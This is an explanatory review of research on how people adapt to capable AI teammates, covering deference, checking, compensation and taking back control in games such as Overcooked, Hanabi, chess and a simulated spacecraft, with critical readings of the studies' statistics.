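# How people adapt to a strong AI teammate that takes the lead

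## What is a strong AI teammate, and in what ways can people adapt to one?

An AI teammate is an AI system that acts on a shared task alongside people, whereas a tool only answers requests. It may carry plates in a cooking game, control the thrust of a simulated spacecraft or take its turn at cards. A strong AI teammate does the task better than the people it works with. Researchers put people on teams with such agents to see whether the people leave more of the task to the agent, intervene, or rearrange their own work to fit.

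A cooking game provides one of the plainest examples of a person adapting to an AI teammate. The person uses the arrow keys to move one cook around a ring-shaped kitchen, while a trained agent moves the other without pausing between steps. They cannot send each other messages. The person carries an onion anticlockwise towards the pot and meets the agent coming clockwise with a plate. Two cooks cannot stand on the same square, according to the players' instructions in *CooT* (2025), a later experiment with this game, so they keep bumping into each other. The agent does not back off, and after a few tries the person turns round and goes the other way. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that usually expected traffic in one direction only and kept colliding with people until the person gave way.

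Nobody had put that agent in charge, but it led in the sense that it determined what the team did next. It led by play, which means acting first or holding to a course so that the others have to fit around it. An agent can also lead by assignment, handing out the work, or by talk, taking up so much of the discussion that its proposals become the team's agenda. An agent can lead by play without being designed to lead, as the one in the ring kitchen did by keeping to a habit it had no reason to drop.

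The person who turned round was adjusting, which means changing one's own role, timing or route to fit what the AI teammate does. In another of Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, which was cramped, the agents kept carrying soup out through one corner, and people learned to keep clear of it.

Another response is deference, in which the person leaves decisions or work to the AI teammate. It shows in a fall in the person's contribution share, the fraction of the team's completed work that one member does. In compensation, the person adds effort or corrections to make up for what they think the AI teammate does badly, whether or not they are right. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, found a sign of compensation in a virtual-reality flight task for crews of three. People who believed the third crew member was an AI made more control movements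 than people in all-human crews, although the third member moved the controls about as often in both cases. One person can show more than one response, as a player may step aside in the corridor and then take over the plates.

The line between a tool and a teammate is less settled than these definitions suggest. In *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (2023), Berretta and colleagues reserve "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration, with some social bonding as well. Interdependence is how far one member's result depends on what the others do, whether they act at the same time or in turn. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues argue that people will hardly feel part of a team with a system unless they see it as pursuing goals and making decisions. By that standard, the same agent could be a teammate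 to one player but not to another.

### Two games: Overcooked and Hanabi

Much of the evidence on agents that lead by play comes from two games. Carroll and colleagues built the research version of Overcooked by simplifying a commercial video game to onions, dishes and soup. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving hatch. Each soup they serve earns the pair 20 points. At every time step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or pick up or put down an item directly in front of it. The floor plan is what makes the game difficult. In the Forced Coordination layout, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, either cook can, but passing onions across the counter saves a long walk.

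Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's hand except their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in rising order. A player has three choices on each turn:

- Give a hint, which names one colour or one rank and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. This costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
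- Discard a card, which wins a token back.
- Play a card, perhaps without knowing what it is. A card that does not fit costs one of three lives.

The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, and zero if it loses all three lives. Bard and colleagues worked out that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of the 25 cards they need. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If a partner spends a token to point at a single red card, that card is probably playable now, since the partner would otherwise have little reason to mention it. This reading is a convention, a shared way of acting or signalling that works only because all partners follow it. Researchers still use the game. *The Convention Gap* (2026) draws on recorded Hanabi games between people and AI players.

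Teammates face different problems in each game. In Overcooked, both players act at once, and a person who sees a collision coming can dodge it. In Hanabi, a player who misreads a hint loses the team a life and learns of the mistake only after playing the card.

### Why an agent can be excellent with its copies and poor with people

Self-play trains an agent by having it play with copies of itself. The agent starts with nearly random moves, and training reinforces the moves that lead to higher scores. Over millions of steps, the copies develop compatible habits. If they all circulate clockwise, for example, moving clockwise works well, and the agent never plays with a partner that requires it to learn anything else.

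In competitive games this narrowness does little harm, because an opponent's mistakes help the agent. In cooperative games, a partner's mistake can ruin the shared plan if the agent has not allowed for it. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent assumes a perfect opponent and picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points, then gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative tree, the agent assumes a perfect partner and aims for a joint reward of 8, but the human errs and both get 1, the worst result on the tree.

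Hanabi shows how arbitrary the habits can be. Bard and colleagues tested ten agents that had learned separately by the same method. Each averaged 20 points or more when playing with a copy of itself, but they did far worse when paired with one another, and some scored close to zero. One agent used colour hints to mark the partner's fourth card as safe to discard, whereas another used different colours to tell the partner which card to play. The scoring rule makes the drop look steeper, since three misunderstandings reduce the team's score to zero. The experiment also paired agents only with other agents, not with people.

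Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online and paired each with one of three kinds of agent for games in five kitchens. One kind had trained by self-play, another within a population of agents, and the third with a model of human play fitted to recorded games between people, about a dozen per kitchen. The third kind scored higher in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two, and its advantage across all five was statistically significant. The human model may have helped simply because it was erratic, in which case any erratic partner would have improved the agent as much. The researchers thought this unlikely but did not rule it out.

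The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation, where a second imitation of human play took the human's place. Carroll and colleagues guess that people worked out how to get a good performance from an inflexible agent, which the imitation could not do. If so, the agent's score included the players' own work to make up for part of its failure. Later training methods have narrowed the gap further. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent scored higher with people in the ring kitchen than an expert human partner did. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) compared six such methods with 73 players.

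### What researchers measure

Because a team's score can hide what each member did to earn it, researchers usually record several things side by side.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Team score | Soups served, cards stacked, targets reached | Who did the work, and whether anyone cooperated |
| Contribution share | Each member's fraction of the completed work | Whether a person held back or a faster agent got there first; help such as clearing the way |
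| Control actions | Key presses, joystick movements | Why the person made them, and whether they helped |
| Messages | How often and how long people speak or write | What they meant, and any coordination through moves alone |
| Ratings | Answers about trust, helpfulness or team feeling | How well the team performed |

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, tested how reliably the score reflects teamwork. They paired students with four kinds of Overcooked agent and counted "constructive interdependencies", meaning cases where one cook's action made the other's next step possible and the item ended up in a served soup instead of being passed back and forth. The correlation between the score and the number of these handovers was 0.81 in the Forced Coordination layout, where nobody can serve alone, but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Teams with one of the agents averaged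 76 points in Counter Circuit with fewer than two constructive handovers a game. The agent may have been idle while the person did its share of the work, and the score would be the same.

The students seem to have tried to cooperate. Depending on the agent, between 70 and 98 per cent of the handovers they began in Counter Circuit were not completed, compared with 37 to 41 per cent in Forced Coordination. The method counts an onion placed on the counter as the start of a handover, but players may put one down for other reasons, so some of these onions may not have been meant for the agent. The difference between the kitchens is still large.

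Contribution share would not have revealed the problem either, because two cooks who each make half the soups at opposite ends of the kitchen have equal shares but hardly work together.

Ratings of a teammate measure how cooperation feels, which can differ from how well the team performs. Attig and colleagues designed two questionnaires to measure this feeling, one on how cooperative a partner seems within a single task and one on the sense of being a team. They tested them on 409 people in three studies, one of which used a cooperative card game, and the answers distinguished better partners from worse ones. In Qin and colleagues' flight task, however, people rated their supposed AI crewmate as more helpful and trustworthy over the sessions, while their teams kept scoring below the all-human teams.

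### When the AI is a person in disguise

The supposed AI crewmate in that experiment was human. Qin and colleagues told participants that "Alice" was an advanced AI that could understand them and talk to them, but an expert experimenter controlled her. Experiments in which a hidden person plays the part of the AI are called Wizard of Oz studies. According to *Researching interactions between humans and machines*, a review of methods, they give researchers close control over what participants encounter and let them try out abilities that no available machine has yet.

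The main weakness of a Wizard of Oz study is that participants are dealing with a person. Alice's timing, errors and phrasing were human, so the experiment is much better evidence of how people act when they believe their partner is an AI than of how they would act with an actual agent and its odd habits. An expert would find it hard to imitate an agent that walks into the same obstacle forty times. Wizard of Oz studies can also give participants false ideas of what machines can do. In this experiment, the person behind Alice knew the task well, whereas the third member of the all-human crews was new to it, so the crews differed in that teammate's skill as well as in whether the teammate was presented as an AI.

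### Which teams the experiments cover

*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 papers covering 54 experimental studies of human-AI teams. In 34 of the papers, the team was one person and one AI. Games were the most common application, ahead of classification tasks such as labelling images. The most common human role was to accept or reject the AI's recommendation and make the final decision. The AI advised in 32 studies and managed others in two.

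Most of the reviewed AI systems waited for a person to decide, so the review offers little evidence about agents that take the lead. Hughes and Habli calculate that 25 of the 54 studies would be excluded under a strict definition of a teammate, which requires the AI to have capabilities of its own and people to perceive it as a teammate. They also argue that findings are unlikely to carry over between types of team. For example, a result about a person who weighs an AI's suggested label has little bearing on a person and an agent chasing the same ball, even though both teams consist of one human and one AI.

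The review underrepresents research on cooking and card games, with only two papers on Overcooked and one on Hanabi. Hughes and Habli searched titles and keywords for "human-AI team", up to April 2025, but research on training agents often uses other terms. Their sample leaves out Carroll and colleagues, for example, who wrote of "coordination". A wider search would add more studies of pairs playing games but few of groups. It might not add many studies from outside the laboratory either. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of the 76 studies in an earlier review by O'Neill and colleagues took place in laboratories.

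## Do people do less when the AI teammate does more?

People leave more decisions to an AI when it is more accurate, and in one experiment they stopped improving as an AI teammate gained influence over the team's resources. There is less evidence that a good AI teammate makes people lazy. A person's share of the work can fall because they trust the agent, are coasting, or have been left nothing useful to do, and researchers can't tell which from the share alone.

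### When checking is not worth the effort

Someone who stops checking a reliable AI teammate's work may be making a sensible choice. Suppose that checking one piece of work takes 1 unit of effort, that a missed error creates 15 units of extra effort, and that a check always catches the error. If the AI errs 15 per cent of the time, a check saves 0.15 × 15 = 2.25 units on average, which is more than it takes. At an error rate of 5 per cent, it saves only 0.75 units. Checking breaks even at one error in 15 pieces of work, or about 6.7 per cent, so a person whose AI teammate's error rate fell from 15 to 5 per cent would be right to stop checking, even though some errors would then get through.

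Dell'Acqua models the same trade-off in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. An AI gives each job candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores follow the density *a*·*s*ᵃ⁻¹, and weak candidates' scores follow its mirror image, *a*·(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹. A larger *a* means a more precise AI, and *a* = 1 means the score is pure noise. The recruiter uses the score to work out how likely the candidate is to be good, then either follows the AI or makes the effort to judge the application, which the model assumes always gives the right answer. If a right decision is worth 1 and the effort subtracts *C*, judging is worthwhile only when that probability is between *C* and 1 − *C*.

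If *C* = 0.1 and half the candidates in the pool are good, an AI with *a* = 2 would be right 75 per cent of the time on its own. The recruiter examines 80 per cent of the applications, and 1 per cent of the final decisions are wrong. With *a* = 3, the AI alone would be right 87.5 per cent of the time, but the recruiter examines only 41 per cent of the applications, and the share of wrong decisions rises to 1.6 per cent. The recruiter is still better off with *a* = 3, because the effort saved outweighs the extra mistakes, but an employer who counts only the mistakes is worse off. As *a* grows further, the errors eventually disappear.

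### Recruiters with better and worse advice

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software job on mathematical ability alone. The right answers were known because the applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured people's mathematics. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw recommendations from an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent or always. The instructions described its accuracy. The AI only gave advice, so it was closer to a tool than a teammate.

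The results cover the last 32 applications, after a practice phase with feedback. They exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check and are adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
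| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

Recruiters clearly deferred more to the better AI. It is less clear whether they "fell asleep", because those with the 85 per cent AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI. The difference in effort comes mainly from recruiters with the weaker AI, who took about ten seconds longer. This looks more like recruiters working harder to make up for poor advice than slacking off because of good advice. The number of times recruiters clicked to open sections of an application did not differ significantly between the groups.

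The claim that the weaker AI led to better decisions has less support. The two groups' rates of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, well within chance. The difference was larger on the scale that took confidence into account, but its statistical significance was borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that it would replicate, partly because the two sets of instructions differed by only a few words and one number. He is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

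Collins also points out that recruiters with the 85 per cent AI could have reached 85 per cent accuracy by accepting every recommendation. Overriding some of them lowered their accuracy to 74 per cent. In the model, a person who makes the effort finds the right answer, but these recruiters, working alone, were right less often than either AI, so more of the same effort would probably not have helped. Experience did not solve the problem. The AI that was always right raised accuracy by 17 percentage points among less experienced recruiters but by only 11 among more experienced ones, who were more willing to override it.

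### What the calculation leaves out

Outside an experiment, people rarely know how often their AI teammate is wrong. They have to judge from a few cases, which are weak evidence. If errors fall at random, an agent that errs 15 per cent of the time has a 27 per cent chance of getting through eight cases without a mistake, compared with 66 per cent for an agent that errs 5 per cent of the time. A person who sees eight correct results may therefore stop checking an agent that still needs checking, and then may never discover its errors. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues reviewed research on human-AI teams and concluded that trust in AI teammates tends to decline over time because people overestimate them at first. If so, people check too little early on.

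An average error rate also doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose an agent makes five errors in 100 cases, one among 90 easy cases and four among ten hard ones, and that missing an error is as bad as the effort of 15 checks. Measured in checks, the total loss is 75 if the person checks nothing, 100 if they check everything, and 25 if they check only the hard cases (10 for the checks and 15 for the one missed error). The best policy is thus to do much less work than before but focus it on the hard cases, provided that the person can tell which cases are hard for the agent. Dell'Acqua's instructions told recruiters that the AI's mistakes concerned close calls. That may not have helped much, since a candidate near the threshold is also hard for a person to judge.

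People can also lose skill when they stop practising, so checking less can make later checks less worthwhile. If a person who once caught every error now catches half, checking an agent that errs 15 per cent of the time saves about 1.1 instead of 2.25, and the error rate at which checking breaks even doubles to about 13 per cent. Dell'Acqua raises this risk, but the recruiters in that study were hired for an hour, which is hardly long enough to show it.

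### Letting an agent act and accepting its answer

The recruiters always made the final decision. An agent that leads through its own play may act before anyone can review its action, so people have to decide in advance whether to let it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both kinds of decision in the same people. In its trivia tournament, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked two AI teammates for each game from a pool of 16.

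On some questions, any player or agent could buzz in as soon as they thought they knew the answer. A wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question and could cost it five points. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game to prevent it from doing this. Other questions came in three parts. For each part, the people first agreed on their own answer, then saw both agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and made the final decision. Muted agents still gave answers here, so a team could use them even if it didn't trust the agent's timing on the buzzer.

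Letting the agents buzz was risky, since 29 per cent of their buzzes were wrong, compared with 20 per cent of people's. One agent interrupted a question early to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to have it muted. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and that together they gained 79 per cent of what they could have if they had known in advance how every question would go.

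Compared with that ideal, 73 per cent of the muting decisions came too late. This is weak evidence of complacency, because a team without foresight has to see some mistakes before it can know that an agent is bad. Muting also lasted for the rest of the game, so it made sense to wait for more evidence. In 18 per cent of cases, teams muted an agent too early, by almost ten questions on average in a game with 20 such questions.

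When the agents only offered answers, people accepted them readily. In about half of the cases, the team had no answer or little confidence in the one it had, and it adopted an agent's answer in 96 per cent of those cases. Teams also became better at choosing between the agents, which suggests they were not deferring blindly. When the two agents disagreed, the share of cases in which the team picked the right one rose from 27 to 75 per cent over the tournament. Final answers were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the people's first answers and 78 per cent for a hypothetical team that always picked the better of its two agents' answers.

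Teams that had the right answer gave it up for an agent's wrong one in 1.7 per cent of cases. Teams that had a wrong answer missed an agent's right one in 3.9 per cent of cases, but this rose to 64.5 per cent when one of the agents had repeated the team's mistake. Teams seem to have taken that agreement as a reason to stop looking, even with a better answer on the screen.

The question writers wanted people and AI to fail in different places, so combining the two may help less on other tasks. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much weaker than current models. A team would presumably have fewer reasons to mute a stronger agent and fewer chances to learn when it is wrong.

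### Trust, idleness or nothing left to do

Trust in the AI explains the results of both experiments better than laziness does. Recruiters followed an AI more when they had reason to think it was accurate, and trivia teams muted agents less when the agents' recent answers had been good. This means people were judging how reliable the agent was when they deferred to it, even if they sometimes judged wrongly.

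Idleness would mean holding back effort that the person knows would help. Psychologists call it social loafing when people work less hard in a group than they would alone. The usual explanation is that responsibility spreads across the group until nobody feels much of it. *Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game* (2024) contrasts loafing with compensation, which is more likely when the task matters to the people doing it.

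Recent experiments with AI give this explanation mixed support. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), about 300 people judged who was responsible after a team had done something morally wrong. People paired with an AI took more of the responsibility on themselves than people paired with another person, with average ratings of 47.8 and 40.8. If people simply shifted responsibility to the AI, those paired with one would have taken less. However, the experiment measured only how much blame people accepted afterwards, not how hard they worked beforehand.

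*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) compared how much people said they had loafed in group discussions with a generative AI, using three interfaces that each gave the AI a different place in the conversation. Participants with strong preferences about the outcome reported less loafing when the AI sat with them at a virtual "roundtable" than with the other two interfaces. Participants with more flexible preferences reported no difference. The effect was borderline and based on self-reports, but it suggests that loafing depends on how the AI takes part and how much the person cares about the result.

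A person with nothing useful left to do can look as idle as one who has stopped trying. In Overcooked, for instance, a cook who reaches the pot after a faster agent has filled it adds nothing by trying harder. *Examining the impact of varying levels of AI teammate influence* (Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing this. The study varied how much influence an AI teammate had over the team's shared resources, and let that influence rise or fall over time. People's own performance could stop improving when the AI's influence rose, whereas falling influence encouraged them to improve.

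People in this experiment may have tried less as the AI took over, but they may also have had fewer shared resources to work with. When an agent gradually releases those resources, its human teammates get more chances to score and practise, so their results could improve without any change in motivation. People also found the task more mentally demanding when the AI had a lot of influence, which is evidence against the idea that they were simply idle. Keeping track of a dominant teammate may itself take effort. Chen and colleagues note that the study lacked the measures to assess fully how the AI's influence affected outcomes.

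Judging by their comments, people's acceptance of the influential agent depended on whether it used its influence over the resources to help them reach their own goals. *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates* (Flathmann and McNeese) reports a separate experiment in which 60 people actively adapted to their AI teammates, even when those teammates changed. When a person's contribution falls, they may therefore be adapting by moving to work that the agent has left open.

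Experimenters could separate the explanations by changing one condition at a time. If people hold back because they trust the agent, they should start checking its work again once they learn that it errs more often than they thought. If they are loafing, they should work harder once others can see each member's effort. If they have run out of useful work, they should do more as soon as the agent leaves them some. Low effort can even come from distrust, as Dell'Acqua notes, citing an earlier experiment with the video game Super Mario.

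People who do less may also know less about the situation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) says that people who oversee automation perform badly when they lose track of what is happening. It attributes this loss of awareness to lapses in monitoring, misplaced trust, too little feedback from the system, and lower engagement when the automation does more. Even a person who was right to leave the routine work to the agent may therefore be slow to notice when it needs help.

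## When do people take control back from a capable AI teammate?

People step in when an AI teammate makes a mistake or does something other than what they had in mind, and sometimes before it has done anything wrong, because they expect it to fail. These early interventions are the hardest to judge. In a simulated spacecraft, people who thought they were flying with an AI worked their own controls much harder than people in all-human crews. Their crews also scored lower, but the experiment does not establish that the extra work was the cause.

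*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) documents all three reasons. Twenty people each did 20 tasks on websites with an agent that clicked and typed for them, and they could pause it or take over at any step. Some intervened because the agent kept repeating a useless action. Some had asked it to buy toothpaste without naming a brand, and intervened when they saw what it was doing and realised they had a preference. People also stopped the agent before it made a mistake, especially on tasks where it had failed before. The ten tasks everyone did took an average of 8.7 steps, of which people took 1.6 themselves. The agent struggled with ordinary menus, so many of these interventions were probably necessary.

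### A spacecraft crew with an AI called Alice

In the spacecraft experiment by Qin and colleagues, an expert experimenter posed as an AI. Three people in separate rooms flew one craft back to Earth through 15 rings. The yaw pilot turned it left and right, the pitch pilot moved it up and down, and the thrust pilot controlled its speed. Each saw only part of the route through a different window. Random turbulence kept pushing the craft off course, so the yaw and pitch pilots had to correct it continually. The rings narrowed from 2.5 times the craft's width for the first five to twice its width for the next five and 1.5 times for the last five. A trial ended when the crew hit or missed a ring, ran out of time or reached Earth.

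The crews flew in three sessions on different days and could pass at most 2,025 rings in total. The rule about talking changed every five trials. Crews had to keep silent, could use only command words such as "up" and "faster", or could speak freely. Ten crews had three people. In the other 12, two people flew with "Alice", a supposed AI played by the experimenter, who spoke through a voice changer and always took the thrust seat.

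The crews with Alice passed fewer rings (F(1,20) = 23.278, p = 0.0001). F compares the difference between the two kinds of crew with the variation within each kind, and this value means that the averages were about two standard deviations apart. The yaw and pitch pilots also pressed their controls more often in the four seconds around each ring when they flew with Alice, a difference that was even larger (F = 44.3 and 36.4).

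The table gives F for each condition. With 22 crews, values above 4.35 are significant at the 5 per cent level. In every significant comparison, crews with Alice scored lower and their human pilots pressed more.

| Condition | Rings passed | Yaw pilot's presses | Pitch pilot's presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy rings | 0.6 | 42.4 | 37.2 |
| Intermediate rings | 5.7 | 49.8 | 38.5 |
| Hard rings | 4.4 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
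| Session 1 | 2.7 | 19.1 | 16.0 |
| Session 2 | 11.3 | 18.9 | 26.5 |
| Session 3 | 14.3 | 25.5 | 16.4 |
| Silence | 13.3 | 33.2 | 29.5 |
| Command words | 12.1 | 43.2 | 42.0 |
| Free speech | 13.9 | 41.4 | 31.9 |

Crews with Alice talked less often and more briefly than all-human crews, and Alice did more of the talking than the human pilots. When the rings got harder, all-human crews talked slightly more and crews with Alice talked less.

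Eye-tracking data also differed between crews with and without Alice. In all-human crews, the pilots' pupils widened as they approached a ring, narrowed just before it and widened again afterwards. With Alice, the pupils stayed wider throughout, which Qin and colleagues interpret as constant high arousal. People also blinked more with Alice, which the researchers take as a sign of either lower engagement or greater mental load. Because those are quite different states, the blinking does little to explain the scores.

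After the first session, people rated Alice as less helpful and less of a leader than all-human crews rated their thrust pilots. By the third session, these differences had disappeared and trust in Alice had risen, but the scores of crews with Alice had not caught up. This mismatch between ratings and scores may have little to do with AI. In *Physiologically-Informed Predictability of a Teammate's Future Actions Forecasts Team Performance*, Qin, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied 17 all-human crews on the same task and found that people rated their crewmates as less helpful from session to session while the crews' scores improved.

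### Did the extra corrections lower the scores?

Qin and colleagues think people pressed more to make up for what they saw as Alice's shortcomings, and that this upset the crew's coordination. Such compensation could plausibly do harm in a shared craft, because an unnecessary turn by the yaw pilot changes the view in all three windows and the pitch pilot has to judge the approach again. A pilot who corrects again before the last correction takes effect may also overshoot and have to steer back.

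The all-human crews provide some indirect support. In the companion study, a model used one second of data on the flight path and two crew members to predict what the third would do in the next half-second. Crews with more predictable members passed more rings. Needless corrections would presumably make a pilot harder to predict. But a crew that is flying well also has less to correct, so good flying could cause the predictability.

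Reduced talk can't be the whole explanation, because crews with Alice compared about as poorly when nobody was allowed to speak (F = 13.3) as when everyone could speak freely (F = 13.9).

The extra control presses don't closely match the pattern of scores either. The difference in presses between the two kinds of crew was clearest on the easy and intermediate rings, yet they scored about the same on the easy ones. On the hard rings, where scores did differ, the difference in presses was much smaller. Extra presses could still do harm by leaving the craft badly placed for later rings. The researchers counted the presses but didn't assess whether each one brought the craft closer to the right path.

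Qin and colleagues also argue that Alice's presence did more damage as the task got harder. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the hard rings always came last, and a crew reached them only by passing all the others. Suppose one crew passes any ring 98 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent, whatever the ring's size. On average, the better crew passes 0.4 more of the first five rings in a trial, 0.9 more of the next five and 1.3 more of the last five, so the gap triples even though difficulty has no effect.

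The published F values also seem inconsistent. If crews that pass more easy rings also tend to pass more hard ones, F for the total score can't exceed the sum of the values for the three difficulty levels, which is 10.7, but the published value is 23.3. Perhaps the researchers calculated the scores by difficulty differently, but the comparison between levels needs caution until someone has checked.

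The two kinds of crew differed in more than what people believed about the third member. Qin and colleagues tested the all-human crews first and then recruited new people to fly with Alice, rather than assigning people at random. They excluded 13 of the 23 all-human crews, five because someone missed a session and eight because of technical faults, but only one of the 13 crews with Alice. The remaining all-human crews may have been unusually committed, since all three people had to turn up three times.

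Alice's expertise was another difference, and it at first seems to make the result more striking, since a better pilot should have raised the score. The thrust seat was also important because, in the version of the task that the companion study describes, crews had 55 seconds to finish but needed at least 60 at the default speed. Alice never gave up that seat, so the people in Alice's crews spent all their time practising steering, while members of all-human crews also had to learn to control the thrust.

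But an expert may fly faster, which leaves the others less time to steer between rings. Alice pressed the controls about as often as human thrust pilots did, but their speeds could still have differed because the researchers counted each press once, however long it lasted. Alice also used a keyboard and an ordinary monitor, while the human thrust pilots had a trackpad and a headset. If the craft did go faster, it covered more of the route in the four seconds around each ring, and the extra steering may have been necessary.

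Experiments can separate these explanations by keeping the partner the same and changing only what people are told about it. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports such an experiment with a bot in a group game, where players decided how many tokens to contribute. Whether players thought the bot was a person or an AI changed their contributions by less than 5 per cent of the tokens they had available. However, they saw only the group's results, so they could not blame the bot for anything in particular, whereas everyone in the spacecraft knew who controlled the speed.

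*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies in which people worked or interacted with either a person or an equally capable agent. People generally saw the agents as less competent, which might lead them to compensate. But on average, task performance, arousal and workload did not differ significantly. These studies looked at pairs, so a third crew member might change the result. Still, the spacecraft experiment is unusual in finding such a large loss.

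*When robots reshape teams* (Spenceley and Mehta, 2026) offers a closer comparison, because the same people worked with both a human and a robot. In each team, two participants searched a virtual building for victims with a navigator, who was either a researcher posing as another participant or a virtual robot controlled by a hidden researcher. Both navigators gave the same kind of directions when asked. Teams found an average of 4.7 victims per trial with the human and 4.2 with the robot, not a significant difference. The mission commanders trusted the robot less, and teams stopped to talk for about six seconds of each three-minute trial with the robot, compared with one second with the human.

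The sample of teams was too small to rule out a real loss. The results are compatible with anything from a slight gain with the robot to about 1.3 fewer victims per trial. The navigator also spoke only when asked, so it affected the others' work less than Alice did. The safest reading of the two experiments is that people watch a supposed AI more closely or work around it, and that nobody has yet shown how much this harms the team's performance.

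### Switching roles with a chess partner

The people flying with Alice could not take over the thrust, so they could only work their own controls harder. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues let people choose their role each turn while playing "hand-and-brain" chess with an AI partner. One partner, the brain, names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the other, the hand, chooses a move with a piece of that type.

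The 21 players came from a chess club and had ratings from 400, a novice, to 2200, a strong club player. Their partner was Maia, a chess program that imitates human play, including its mistakes. Maia was set to a rating of 1500, so it was much stronger than some of the players and much weaker than others. Nobody told the players how good it was. After a short practice, each played one full game against a computer opponent close to their own rating.

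Players kept their role on 762 moves and switched on 405. Not all of these switches were attempts to take control. Each player's switches alternated between the two roles, so about half gave the person the choice of piece and half gave it to the AI. Many players felt they had more control as the brain, which chooses the piece, but the hand also makes a real decision by choosing where that piece moves.

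Before a switch, players looked at more of the board, which suggests that they were considering more options. Their faces did not show more surprise than at other times, and the position was not measurably more critical. A position is critical when a lot depends on the next move, whether or not the player finds it hard. A model that used only eye movements and timing predicted when someone would switch barely better than chance.

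The interviews are more informative about why people switched roles. Players often took the hand role when there were too many possible moves, and let the AI narrow them down. They took the brain role when they were afraid of a blunder. One player, who blamed the AI for losing a knight early on, then chose the brain role to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in". Another gave the AI an easy decision to see whether it would notice a piece in danger. Players therefore sometimes switched to test the AI and learn something useful for later turns.

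Players made worse moves on turns when they switched. Chess engines measure the loss from a poor move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The average loss was 79 centipawns after a switch and 60 otherwise, and the estimated increase was 28.8 per cent after adjusting for differences between players. Switching may not have caused the worse moves, since players may have switched because they found the position difficult, in which case the next move would probably have been worse anyway. Nargund and colleagues also combined switches in both directions, so we can't tell from their figure whether the poorer moves were associated with taking the choice of piece or giving it up.

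Players who won rated their partner more highly. On scales from 0 to 6, the 13 winners gave it an average of 3.4 for trust and 2.8 for cohesion, the sense of being a team. The eight who lost or drew gave it 2.4 and 1.9. The winners were also more satisfied and felt more in agreement with the AI's moves. Only the difference in cohesion was statistically significant (p = 0.025), and one significant result among four comparisons is not strong evidence.

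Winners may have judged the AI more favorably because winning made them generous, or because it was a better partner for them. The AI's rating was fixed at 1500 while the opponent's varied with the player's, so a player rated 700 had a partner far better than the opponent, and a player rated 2000 had one far worse. If weaker players won more often, this difference could explain why winners thought more highly of the AI. Comparing winners and losers of similar strength would help to separate the two effects.

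### What makes an intervention useful

A correction is useful if the team does better than it would have done had the person left the agent alone. Even when the agent has made a mistake, the person may make a worse one, and a team that does better than the person would alone may still do worse than the agent would. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyses a study in which clinicians assessed possible melanomas. Clinicians with AI support did better than those without it, but probably slightly worse than the AI by itself. They seem to have overruled good advice more often than they corrected bad advice.

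Whether a person's interventions help overall depends on how often the agent errs. Suppose a person catches 80 per cent of an agent's errors but also interferes with 10 per cent of its correct actions, and that spoiling a correct action does as much harm as fixing an error does good. If the agent errs in 20 of 100 actions, the person fixes 16 errors and spoils eight correct actions. If it errs in only five, the person fixes four and spoils nine or ten. The same habits do more harm than good once the agent errs in fewer than one in nine actions.

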